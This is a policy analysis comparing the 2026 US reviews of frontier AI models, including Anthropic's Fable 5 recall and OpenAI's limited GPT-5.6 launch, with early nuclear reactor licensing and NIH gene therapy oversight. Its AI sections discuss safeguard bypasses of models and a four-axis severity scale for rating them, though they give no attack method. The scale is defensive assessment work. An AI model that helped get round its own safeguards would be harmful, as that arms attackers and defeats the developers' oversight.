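A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the bureau plainly went beyond what the statute allows. The second argument rarely succeeds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, used it to challenge its blacklisting by the bureau, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the listing. Anthropic might have had a better case than most, because the bureau had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model, but its newest products would have been off the market while it fought the case.

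The bureau's regulations also generally allow an internal appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. He would have had to overrule a letter signed by his own superior to grant it.

Customers were in an even weaker position. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the United States on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a court with little to decide.

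### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

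Accounts differ on how closely officials controlled the list of customers. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) says the government had vetted the partners. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that officials had to approve access one customer at a time.

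On 8 July, twelve days after the preview, the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. The Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made either company's models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Fable 5 is at least the subject of a disputed report, but there is no report to examine in OpenAI's case. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the process was "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. He said officials were unprepared because they had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

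OpenAI gave up an open launch and some control over who its first customers would be. Formally, it had agreed to a request, so there was no decision to appeal. The Center for American Progress argues that the company can hardly have felt free to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, although OpenAI presented the limited launch as the best way to widen access. It also said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default. OpenAI wants Congress to replace differing state laws with one national standard.

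The two interventions also had different effects, since Anthropic lost products that customers were already using, while OpenAI postponed a wider launch. This supports one argument for approval before release, that a refusal disrupts fewer people than a recall. That advantage depends on the review being likely to find the problem in time, and testing Fable 5 before its launch did not prevent the later dispute.

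### The framework and what came after it

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished it around 1 August. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with selected companies. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms (Fortune, 2026). The text may not have been final, as attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting.

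Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework, based on information from people whom officials had briefed. The framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, it limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is responsible for it.

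The missing definitions are surprising because the order called for a measured threshold of cyber capability. The National Security Agency may have set one without showing it to the companies. Otherwise, officials are using their judgement to decide which models to cover, which is much closer to an open-ended, case-by-case approach than the order suggests.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more informative, because the models are tested with the safeguards the public will get. But any serious problem found at that stage will be expensive to fix.

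The order classifies only the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy argues that the rest of the framework appears to be unclassified because officials showed it to private companies. In August, the group filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating firms. It sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It asked the court to order them to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of September.

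The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered or who had access to it. In early November the technology news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. By the start of December there were still no reports that it had been published.

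Protect Democracy told the court in September that new models were already going through the review. OpenAI had released its Astra model by then, but without the framework or any published test results, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra was reviewed, what evidence OpenAI supplied or whether officials asked for changes. GPT-5.6 is effectively the last model with a public record of an individual decision.

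CAISI used to publish reports on the models it tested. In June, administration officials told it to pause the reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. The unit has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that it had no permanent head and had still not resumed publishing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

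The administration has also drawn the centre closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there in October because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think the move could bring it more prominence and money.

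Schuett and colleagues' case for flexible oversight depends on regulators building expertise. But in 2026, the US government took on decisions about individual frontier models while its main testing unit had little money and no settled leadership.

### A severity scale from the first company affected

Anthropic's main complaint in June was that a narrow bypass should not be enough to justify recalling a model. It then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for telling narrow bypasses from serious ones. It published an early version, which has four axes, after Fable 5 returned.

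| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can learn the technique more easily |

Anthropic explains that the assessor adds up the four scores to get one of five levels: informational, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may raise the level, for instance if the bypass exposes a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass counts as informational, however easy or well known it is.

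A bypass's severity therefore depends on what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would score as severe, but the same bypass would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect Log4Shell.

By the same reasoning, the bypass that led to the June order would probably score zero too, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report. Anthropic, which suffered from that order, has thus helped write a standard under which the order looks mistaken. The standard may still be right, because a measure of harm should reflect how much difference a bypass makes, and blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can switch to another.

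The scale favours companies that catch up later. The first company to reach a new level of hacking ability would face the strictest scores, and later ones would face milder scores because the comparison would then include the leader's model. The greater danger is that the scale becomes too lenient for everyone. If five companies release models with the same dangerous ability, a bypass of any one model's safeguards may score low even though attackers are better equipped than before.

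The scale may still suit the companies behind it in another way. Anthropic wants to use the scores to decide how quickly a developer should respond, and promises to start deploying a fix as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe kind. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do that, but a developer that has released its weights can't fix the copies other people already have. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run large cloud services.

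Anthropic has said it hopes this work will become the basis for industry-wide rules, and it has invited outside criticism. In June, Lutnick noted the company's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. Because the framework is secret, the public can't tell whether officials now use the scale or anything like it. Anthropic, the first applicant, has therefore supplied a draft standard, which is one sign of regulatory capture, but there is no public evidence that the government adopted it, let alone adopted it without checking it.

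The order to Anthropic influenced other companies more immediately. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Although the order bound only Anthropic, other companies had reason to prepare for similar orders, much as companies had studied the FTC's privacy settlements.

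### Who got different treatment

Anthropic says its tests showed that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. If so, it seems inconsistent that the government withdrew Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 on sale. Officials could answer that they were concerned about the much stronger abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, which GPT-5.5 lacked. That would be a relevant difference, but they have not publicly given it as their reason. The Center for American Progress suspects a worse reason, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk", but nothing published so far establishes the actual reason.

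*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that the plan exempts open models, which is harder to defend on security grounds. Anthropic says the models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration include Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has released earlier K2 models openly. If anything, review before release matters more for open models, because users can strip their safeguards and developers cannot recall them.

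There are arguments for exempting open models from review. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that open models increase competition and help defenders, and that early restrictions would leave the market to a few closed developers. A US review would also do nothing about open models released abroad. Closed models may have been more capable at the time, but that would justify a capability threshold, not a blanket exemption.

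Access to the framework was unequal too. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable capture and entrench those companies' models.

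The warning applies to some companies more than others. Developers of open models are exempt from the review, which gives them an advantage even if they have not read the exemption. Companies far behind the frontier also lose little from the secrecy for now, because the framework probably does not cover them. Secrecy does the most harm to a closed developer that is about to catch up. It has to plan its next model without knowing where the threshold lies, how long the review takes in practice or what officials will ask for, while its larger rivals have at least seen the text. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favors incumbents in general.

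### Faults of secrecy and faults of deciding case by case

The main complaints about the 2026 reviews, secrecy and case-by-case decisions, have different causes and would need different remedies. A government can decide individual cases in public, as the SEC did, or apply a general rule in secret. Many critics object to both together. Axios' *AI+ Government*, for instance, describes "case-by-case interventions without clear rules".

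| Complaint | Would publishing the criteria and reasons fix it? | Would a general rule fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that officials did not invite cannot see what the review requires | Yes | Only if the rule is public |
| Nobody can compare Anthropic's treatment with OpenAI's | Mostly | Only if the government also explains how it applied the rule |
| Anthropic learned after release that a narrow bypass could cost it the product | Not for the first company | Yes, if officials foresee the problem |
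| Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply | No | Only if the rule also sets a procedure |
| Courts can barely review the order | No | No, that would take a statute |
| Open models with similar abilities escape review | No | No, the exemption is itself a general rule |

Secrecy accounts for the first two complaints and makes several others worse. It also allows abuses that would be difficult to hide in a public process. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration quietly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under the present arrangements.

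The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the process secret. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers what to look for, and developers might train their models to pass it. The coalition accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts. But these risks hardly explain why the public cannot know which officials make the decision, how a company can contest it, or how the government chooses trusted partners.

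The Cato Institute dislikes any approval before release and expects it to lead to regulatory capture and political favouritism. But it considers the current process worse in some ways than formal licensing, in which Congress would define the agency's powers and the agency would have to give public reasons and hear appeals. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to set the limits.

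Neither criticism is much help in predicting how individual decisions would work under such a statute. The only serious fault in the 2026 record that clearly comes from deciding case by case is that the first company had to have its product withdrawn to learn what the government would object to. Publishing the reasons would have spared the second company that experience, but none had been published when OpenAI launched two weeks later.

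## Nuclear reactors licensed before general safety rules existed

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US nuclear programme from 1946 until the mid-1970s, had the legal power that officials lacked when they reviewed AI models in 2026. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and required them to get a licence for each reactor. But the Act also required the AEC to promote the new industry and keep making nuclear weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history by the agency's successor, concludes that these duties proved incompatible.

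### Why the AEC judged reactors one at a time

In 1954, engineers knew too little to write standards for every part of a reactor. They had little data on how radiation changes reactor materials, how long steel lasts under stress inside a reactor, or how water reacts with uranium and other metals. The Atomic Energy Commission also wanted companies to try different designs, since no type was yet clearly the most promising. So its staff assessed each proposal individually, using the applicant's information about the site, construction, operating plan and safety features.

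The AEC did write general rules on subjects it understood better. Expert committees had been recommending limits on radiation exposure since 1934, and the AEC turned their advice into regulations that took effect in 1957. It tightened these early limits in 1961, and in 1971 it proposed to cut the releases it allowed from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, with specific requirements where regulators understand the risk and supervised judgement elsewhere.

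Licensing had two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the application. To grant the permit, the commissioners needed only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. Once the plant was finished, the company needed an operating licence before it could load fuel, and to grant one the AEC had to be satisfied that the plant fully met its safety requirements.

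The gap between the two steps left several years for the missing research. AEC officials knew it was questionable to let construction start before they had settled every safety issue, but they saw no other way for the industry to grow quickly.

### Fermi 1

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Toledo and 35 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type that can produce more fuel than it uses, and was cooled by liquid sodium. Engineers had much less experience with this type than with water-cooled reactors. The advisory committee told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in an internal report that there was not enough information to assure that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It also doubted that the company could answer the committee's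 questions on its proposed schedule.

Congress learned of the advisory committee's doubts almost by accident. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, tried to convince a congressional committee that private industry was making progress. He said the company had already spent $8 million and that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC was still considering the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the doubts. The AEC offered its congressional overseers a copy of the advisory committee's report only if they kept it confidential, and refused to give one to the governor of Michigan.

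On 2 August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. The company had agreed to run tests to answer the advisory committee's questions, and the commissioners added the word "conditional" to show that the company had to resolve those questions before it could operate the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one at that stage. But he thought the chances of resolving the questions were very good, and feared that waiting would delay "a very important program".

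The AEC had its own reasons to approve, so this does not look like ordinary regulatory capture. Walker and Wellock explain that it wanted visible progress on an advanced design, and that its overseers in Congress kept threatening to have the government build reactors itself if private companies were too slow. A regulator that is also responsible for an industry's success may therefore be lenient even toward an applicant with no influence over it.

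Congress responded in 1957 by giving the advisory committee a statutory basis, making its reports on applications public, and requiring public hearings on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because they were part of an accident insurance bill it badly wanted. The reforms addressed the secrecy of the Fermi decision but let the AEC keep deciding case by case.

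Three labour unions challenged the permit. The AEC held long hearings and upheld its decision in 1959, but an appeals court set the permit aside. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court restored it. The majority held that Congress had intended a step-by-step process, so the AEC could accept reasonable assurance about a reactor "of the general type proposed" and leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate it. The majority would not assume that the AEC would neglect its duty at that stage.

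Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He thought the Act required the safety finding before construction, because "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He added that no agency wants to be responsible for a costly and useless project. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954, when Congress was debating the bill. He withdrew an amendment to address it only after the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a construction permit and a licence were equivalent.

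By the time the Court ruled, the company had filled the reactor's main cooling system with sodium. The reactor first ran in 1963, spent two years in low-power tests, and received its high-power licence in December 1965. Ten months later, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi – Unit 1*, a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. Two fuel assemblies began to melt. Radiation alarms sounded, and the operators shut the reactor down without any abnormal release to the environment. Restarting the reactor took nearly four years, and in 1972 the company decided to close it for good.

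A reactor that the AEC had licensed as safe partly melted within a year of starting high-power operation. The accident does not prove that the advisory committee was right in 1956, because the committee had complained that nobody had enough information, and the AEC had nine more years to gather it before issuing the high-power licence. It also does not prove that the money already spent led the AEC to approve an unsafe reactor, since the safeguards worked well enough to protect the public.

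### Whether money already spent led to approval

Other cases give Douglas's warning some support. In the early 1970s, campaigners asked a federal court to shut down twenty operating reactors over doubts about their emergency cooling. The court refused a preliminary injunction, partly because it expected substantial economic harm to the utilities and the public. In 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for Byron, a nearly finished plant in Illinois, because it doubted the contractors' quality control. Such refusals were very unusual. The plant received its licence later that year, after an appeal and more hearings. The second review may have been sound, but few officials would want to scrap a plant that had cost billions of dollars.

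However, sunk costs can also weaken an applicant, because a company with a lot of money tied up in an unfinished project will often accept a condition to get it moving again. In the late 1960s, environmentalists objected to the warm water that power plants discharged into rivers and lakes. The AEC said it had no authority over the problem, and utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers. They soon found that lawsuits and delays to expensive plants cost them more than the towers did. By 1971, most nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waterways included cooling systems.

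An AI developer that applied for approval after training a model would be in a similar position. Because the developer had already spent the money, the regulator would be under pressure not to refuse, but the developer would also be more willing to accept conditions that the regulator could impose quickly.

### Approving plants faster than anyone could learn from them

Regulators are supposed to learn enough from case-by-case approval to write good rules. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved plants too quickly for that to work well. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, and its rival Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Utilities bought four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

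The new plants were also much bigger. Before the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant started operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units, most of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Operating experience was still limited to units of roughly 200 megawatts or less. The AEC gained experience in reviewing applications with each permit, but it could not observe how a large reactor behaved until one was operating.

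The AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. A review could still be fairly quick if nobody objected. *Ten months to obtain an AEC construction permit*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, gives the example of the Monticello plant, whose owner decided to build it in December 1965 and had the permit by June 1967. But by Kaplow's break-even reasoning, the case for general rules was strong, because the AEC received dozens of similar applications a year.

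The AEC published draft General Design Criteria for comment in 1967 and adopted a final set in February 1971. The final criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those that already had construction permits, so the AEC's individual decisions became the model for its general requirements. Many of the criteria were open-ended. Criterion 35, for example, required a system to provide "abundant emergency core cooling" but set no amount. The AEC admitted that the criteria were incomplete and promised to add detail later.

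### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must get more water to the fuel before it melts. Regulators had long treated the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, as the last defence if that system failed. But in October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melting core might break through the containment of the larger new plants. Public safety now depended much more on the emergency cooling system, which engineers had barely tested.

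In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model reactor. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant, but high steam pressure kept the coolant from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The result showed that the AEC's methods for predicting how emergency systems would behave were unreliable. It did not show that the systems would fail in a real reactor, because the model differed from one in many ways.

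The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from its overseers in Congress. In June 1971 it issued interim limits without holding a hearing first. Companies had to show by calculation that their plants would stay within the limits during an accident. Reactor manufacturers supplied many of the models for these calculations, but the AEC did not simply accept them. For example, it made six changes to General Electric's model, including a more pessimistic assumption about how soon part of the core would get wet.

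Opponents then used the licensing cases of individual plants to challenge the limits. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, raised 31 safety objections. The licensing board rejected 17, the group dropped three, and the board accepted one for a hearing. The board treated the other ten as challenges to the AEC's general requirements. Before it decided how to handle those ten, the AEC announced a single national hearing on emergency cooling, and the board ruled that they belonged there.

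The national hearing began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcript filled more than 22,000 pages, and the testimony showed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the interim limits. At the end of 1973 the AEC adopted a final rule, which is now section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations. Its main limits concern the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

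| | Interim limits, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Damage to the cladding | No more than 1 percent of all the cladding reacts with water or steam | Oxidation of no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point |
| Hydrogen | No separate limit | No more than 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
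| Shape of the core | Coolant can still reach the fuel | Coolant can still reach the fuel |
| Long-term cooling | The system keeps removing heat for an extended period | The system keeps removing heat for an extended period |

The long hearing changed the numerical limits only slightly. Its main benefit was that the AEC could settle the question once for every plant, after outsiders had questioned the experts in public. It also gave utilities fixed limits to design to, which the requirement for "abundant" cooling had not done.

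The AEC licensed the Pilgrim plant over objections in September 1972, while the national hearing was still going on. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), Judge Carl McGowan upheld the licence, reasoning that if every plant had to wait for the hearing, objectors could impose a moratorium on licensing. A year later, in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), Judge Spottswood Robinson rejected the campaigners' renewed attempt to shut down the twenty reactors. He warned that if any critical testimony were enough to close a plant, the agency could never investigate higher standards without risking the closure of plants it had already licensed. Both judges' concerns were reasonable, but plants kept opening under interim limits that the AEC was still reconsidering.

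By then Congress had split the AEC in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development.

The cooling rule also did not prevent the worst accident at a US nuclear power plant. Regulators and companies had assumed that a reactor would most likely lose its coolant through a break in a large pipe. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected and shared the information. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to do that. A regulator that decides case by case needs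 something similar from the start, because a near miss at one plant may be the best evidence about the risks at another.

### How much regulation added to costs

US nuclear plants became far more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s, and experts still disagree about how much of the increase came from regulation. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen blamed most of it on constantly changing requirements. He estimated that longer construction times roughly doubled the cost of a plant and that extra labour and materials doubled it again. In his account, new safety requirements forced companies to redo finished work while they paid interest on plants that had no revenue yet.

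Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). They found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety regulation explained only part of that increase. Indirect expenses and safety regulation are hard to separate completely, since a plant may need more supervisors because regulators demand more checks.

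The low prices of the 1960s also make a poor baseline. General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek, and General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on fixed-price plants before both companies stopped selling them. Part of the later price increase therefore came from customers starting to pay the real cost. Utilities also had similar trouble with very large coal plants, which did not need the AEC's approval.

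The variety of designs was another cause of high costs. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel compared French and US reactors in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (2015). They found that experience with a design reduced the cost of later reactors only when the same engineering firm built them, and that having fewer designs under construction at once shortened building times. Case-by-case licensing made it easier for US utilities to order customised plants but did not force them to. The evidence supports the claim that changing requirements after construction has started is expensive, but it does not show that the AEC would have saved money by writing detailed rules in 1955, when it might well have got them wrong.

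### Part 53 and the newest reactors

The rules that grew out of those early licences lasted a long time. Companies could license a reactor in two steps under Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, or in one step under the later Part 52. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that both largely suit large water-cooled reactors. Many newer designs do not fit them well. Utilities were already buying water-cooled reactors in large numbers before 1971, so the rules did not create the dominance of these reactors. But the rules made it harder for other designs to compete, because a company with a different design had to work out which requirements applied to it and seek exemptions from the rest.

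In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework that would work for any type of reactor. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. It relies more on analysing the risks of each design and less on requirements written for a particular technology. According to the NRC, it also matches security requirements to the danger a plant poses and lets developers complete licensing in stages. Part 53 is optional, so companies can still use the older routes. The NRC issued it during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations that President Trump had ordered, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

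Ho Nieh of the NRC said that the old rules dated from a time when regulators knew less about the technology and had weaker tools for evaluating safety, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. That is a fair reason to replace them, but early terms can last for decades. The general criteria that the AEC had modelled on its 1960s permits were 55 years old when Part 53 took effect.

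Early developers of advanced reactors had some influence on Part 53, though there is little sign that any one of them wrote it to suit itself. Nobody could apply under the rule before it took effect, so no first applicant could set its terms through an application. TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, applied under the older Part 50 in 2024. The industry had more influence through shared methods. The utility Southern Company led a project, supported by the Department of Energy, to develop a method that uses risk estimates to choose which accidents a reactor must withstand. The NRC endorsed that method in 2020 for use under the older rules, and Part 53 takes a similar approach.

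A related proposal could give early movers a clearer advantage. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that the NRC also wants to let applicants rely, in certain circumstances, on reactor approvals and tests from the departments of Energy and War. Companies with reactors already approved or tested by those departments would then have less to prove to the NRC than rivals without them.

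## Gene therapy trials reviewed one protocol at a time

The Atomic Energy Commission approved large reactors faster than it could learn from them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research for the US government, also knew little about gene therapy when it began reviewing trials. But NIH had only a few applications at first and could see early results within months. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee initially reviewed every trial in public, then fewer as experience grew, until NIH ended the reviews in 2019.

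### Questions drafted before the first application

By the early 1970s, biologists could combine DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew how dangerous the results might be, so NIH set up a committee in 1974 to advise its director. The committee's first guidelines, published in 1976, covered laboratory work. Some officials wanted to issue them as formal regulations but never did, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money for such research, so NIH's main sanction was to cut off funding. It used this sanction against Martin Cline, a US researcher who had tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 to avoid the committee.

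Fears about laboratory work had faded by 1982, when a presidential commission suggested that the committee turn to reviewing experiments on people. The committee agreed to examine the protocol, or detailed plan, for each trial and advise the NIH director on whether to approve it. In 1984 a working group of 15 scientists, doctors, lawyers, ethicists and policy experts began drafting questions for applicants. The resulting "Points to Consider", published in 1985, listed more than 100 questions that researchers would have to answer about the science and ethics of a proposed trial, but did not specify how good the answers had to be.

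Under the document's one firm rule, the committee would not "at present" consider attempts to alter reproductive cells, since patients could pass those changes on to their children. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021) recounts that three members of the working group, which included Walters, drafted this passage over lunch. The rule stayed in force without substantive change until 2019, so terms that officials describe as temporary can last for decades.

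The committee revised the questions in 1986 and again in 1989, after handling its first application. Researchers could therefore read the questions years before anyone applied, whereas the criteria for the 2026 AI reviews are still secret.

### The first approved trials

W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist in the working group, suggested some of the wording on reproductive cells and then helped submit the first application. An applicant had therefore helped write the questions, and NIH was reviewing its own employees. Both are warning signs of regulatory capture, but the committee and the NIH director still made the applicants change their plans.

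In 1988, Anderson and Steven Rosenberg, an NIH cancer surgeon, asked to put a marker gene into patients' immune cells. They wanted to trace the cells and learn why an experimental cancer treatment worked for only some patients. Some committee members wanted more animal studies first, but most thought the risk acceptable because the trial would include only ten patients, none likely to live more than 90 days, according to The Cancer Letter's *Realities Of The 1989 Budget* (1988).

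The researchers had also withheld some data, fearing that disclosure would stop a journal from publishing their work. Committee members objected but approved the trial by 16 votes to 5. James Wyngaarden, the NIH director, rejected that result and said the committee would not be "held hostage" to a medical journal, The Cancer Letter reported. Rosenberg (2021) recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the researchers supplied more data and a second vote in December was unanimous. They treated the first patient in May 1989.

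On 31 July 1990 the committee approved two trials that used gene transfer as a treatment. One was for children whose immune systems fail for lack of an enzyme. Doctors would take a child's white blood cells, add a working gene for the enzyme and return the cells. In June a subcommittee had tentatively approved the trial on eight conditions, and NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990) record how the researchers met them. They put a stronger warning about cancer in the consent form, agreed to stop after two deaths caused by the therapy, and specified which patients could join and how doctors would follow them up. They also needed further approval before infusing cells into a child's abdomen.

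The committee also required full data from a related experiment in Milan. Claudio Bordignon had found there that a patient's immune cells survived in mice about as well as normal cells after he added the missing gene. The evidence was imperfect, because he had used a different vector (the carrier that takes the gene into the cell) and the patient was too healthy to have qualified for the US trial. The committee discussed both problems and approved the trial by 16 votes to 1.

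In the other trial, Rosenberg's team would treat patients with advanced cancer using immune cells altered to make tumour necrosis factor, a protein that can shrink tumours but is also toxic. Based on the cells' output in the laboratory, the planned starting dose would make less than 1 percent of the amount of the protein that patients had tolerated by infusion, but the cells might make more in the body. The team had tested the cells in monkeys, but without a drug that patients would receive with the cells.

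Committee members spent much of the discussion on the consent form. The trial was meant to find the highest dose patients could tolerate, but the form repeatedly called it a treatment, and one member worried that patients would think its purpose was to treat their cancer. During a break, Rosenberg and several members rewrote the opening paragraphs and agreed to add a separate section on the new protein. The committee then approved the trial by 17 votes to none, subject to a final check of the form.

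In both cases, the committee improved the warnings and safeguards more than it resolved the scientific uncertainty. However, the *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1991) list interim reports from both teams at a meeting the following February.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to approve these trials, but two reviews may be little better than one if each reviewer counts on the other to catch mistakes. Before the committee voted on an ovarian cancer trial, the FDA's Henry Miller suggested that undecided members vote in favour because his agency would also review the trial, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. The committee approved it by 10 votes to 4.

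### How NIH gave up individual review

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) explains that case-by-case review was critical at first because "each new protocol invariably set a new precedent". But by 1995, the committee had approved 113 protocols, more than 1,000 patients had joined trials worldwide, and many new applications resembled earlier ones.

In March 1995 the committee voted to stop reviewing trials that were not novel. Of the 36 protocols researchers submitted after the change took effect in July, only six needed the committee's approval, and five of those were already in the queue. NIH cancelled two meetings in 1996 because there was nothing novel to discuss.

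Review could still be slow for researchers who lacked evidence. According to an NIH notice, the committee unanimously deferred a brain tumour trial in March 1995 because earlier experiments had provided too little evidence. The researchers agreed to do new experiments and submitted a revised protocol seven months later.

In July 1996 NIH director Harold Varmus, who had served on the 1984 working group, proposed abolishing the committee and leaving all approvals to the FDA. He backed down under pressure from Congress and bioethics advocates, according to BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise*. Under the compromise, set out in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997), the committee kept discussing novel trials in public but could no longer block them. Any three members could call for a full discussion, and the committee had 15 working days to decide whether to hold one.

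| Period | Trials the committee discussed in public | Did the trial need NIH's approval? |
|---|---|---|
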